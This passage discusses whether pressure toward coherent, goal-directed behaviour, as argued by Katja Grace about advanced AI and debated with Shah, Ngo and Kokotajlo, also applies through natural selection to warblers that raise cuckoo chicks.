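Exploiters might push animals toward coherence even if they don't make them fully coherent. Katja Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments describe a pressure of this kind. Grace was writing about advanced AI, so applying the argument to birds is an inference.

Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a creature twitching on the ground could be getting what it wants, if it wants that exact series of twitches. Coherence therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, and doesn't by itself imply that an agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

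Grace accepted this but objected that an argument can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out the others, and that an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may still have conflicting preferences. Grace compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second to move once the couple agree.

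On this account, pressure towards coherence can act in three ways. An agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents may favour more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Grace mainly discussed agents that reform themselves, and expected the other two to be similar without having thought them through.

According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can notice the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter to it, the loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its preferences. Natural selection can change a population of host warblers even if no warbler meets any of these conditions. Selection requires heritable differences between birds, and the birds with the better rule must leave more young.

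The end result may differ too. AI Impacts notes that when someone else changes an agent, it is less clear that coherence adds anything to that person's wish for the agent to share their preferences. Natural selection has no wishes, but it similarly favours warblers that raise more of their own young, and will make them more coherent only where coherence helps them do so.

Grace didn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still choose inconsistently between certain well-known pairs of gambles, so hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans fully coherent.

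In the discussion that followed, Shah said that Grace had misunderstood his objection. He agreed that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but he objected to the idea that an agent must care about things just because it is intelligent. They largely agreed that an agent with weak goals has some reason to pursue them more consistently. That pressure probably doesn't exist for an agent with no goals, and neither knew how strong it would be for agents in between.

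Richard Ngo had a more basic objection. He didn't think anyone could say what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. Grace relied on a difference between an agent's preferences and its behaviour, but she defined preferences by what the agent tends to do.

Ngo compared utility with the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them, but that wouldn't tell us what a real person's health points are. Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a system of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help with triage but thought it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

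Spurrett offers a partial answer by treating preferences as real states inside an animal that help it choose between actions. Rats, for example, will trade sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, which suggests that they can compare very different rewards. Herring gulls prefer to sit on some eggs rather than others, depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture. So birds plausibly have preferences about eggs that could conflict.

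But Spurrett also allows that an animal may have preferences about some things and not others. For instance, it might have detailed preferences about food but switch between feeding and other activities without comparing their value. Similarly, a warbler might prefer some eggs to others but have no preference between raising its own young and raising a cuckoo. Feeding the cuckoo then wouldn't conflict with anything the warbler wants, and selection would act against its rule only because the warbler leaves fewer young.
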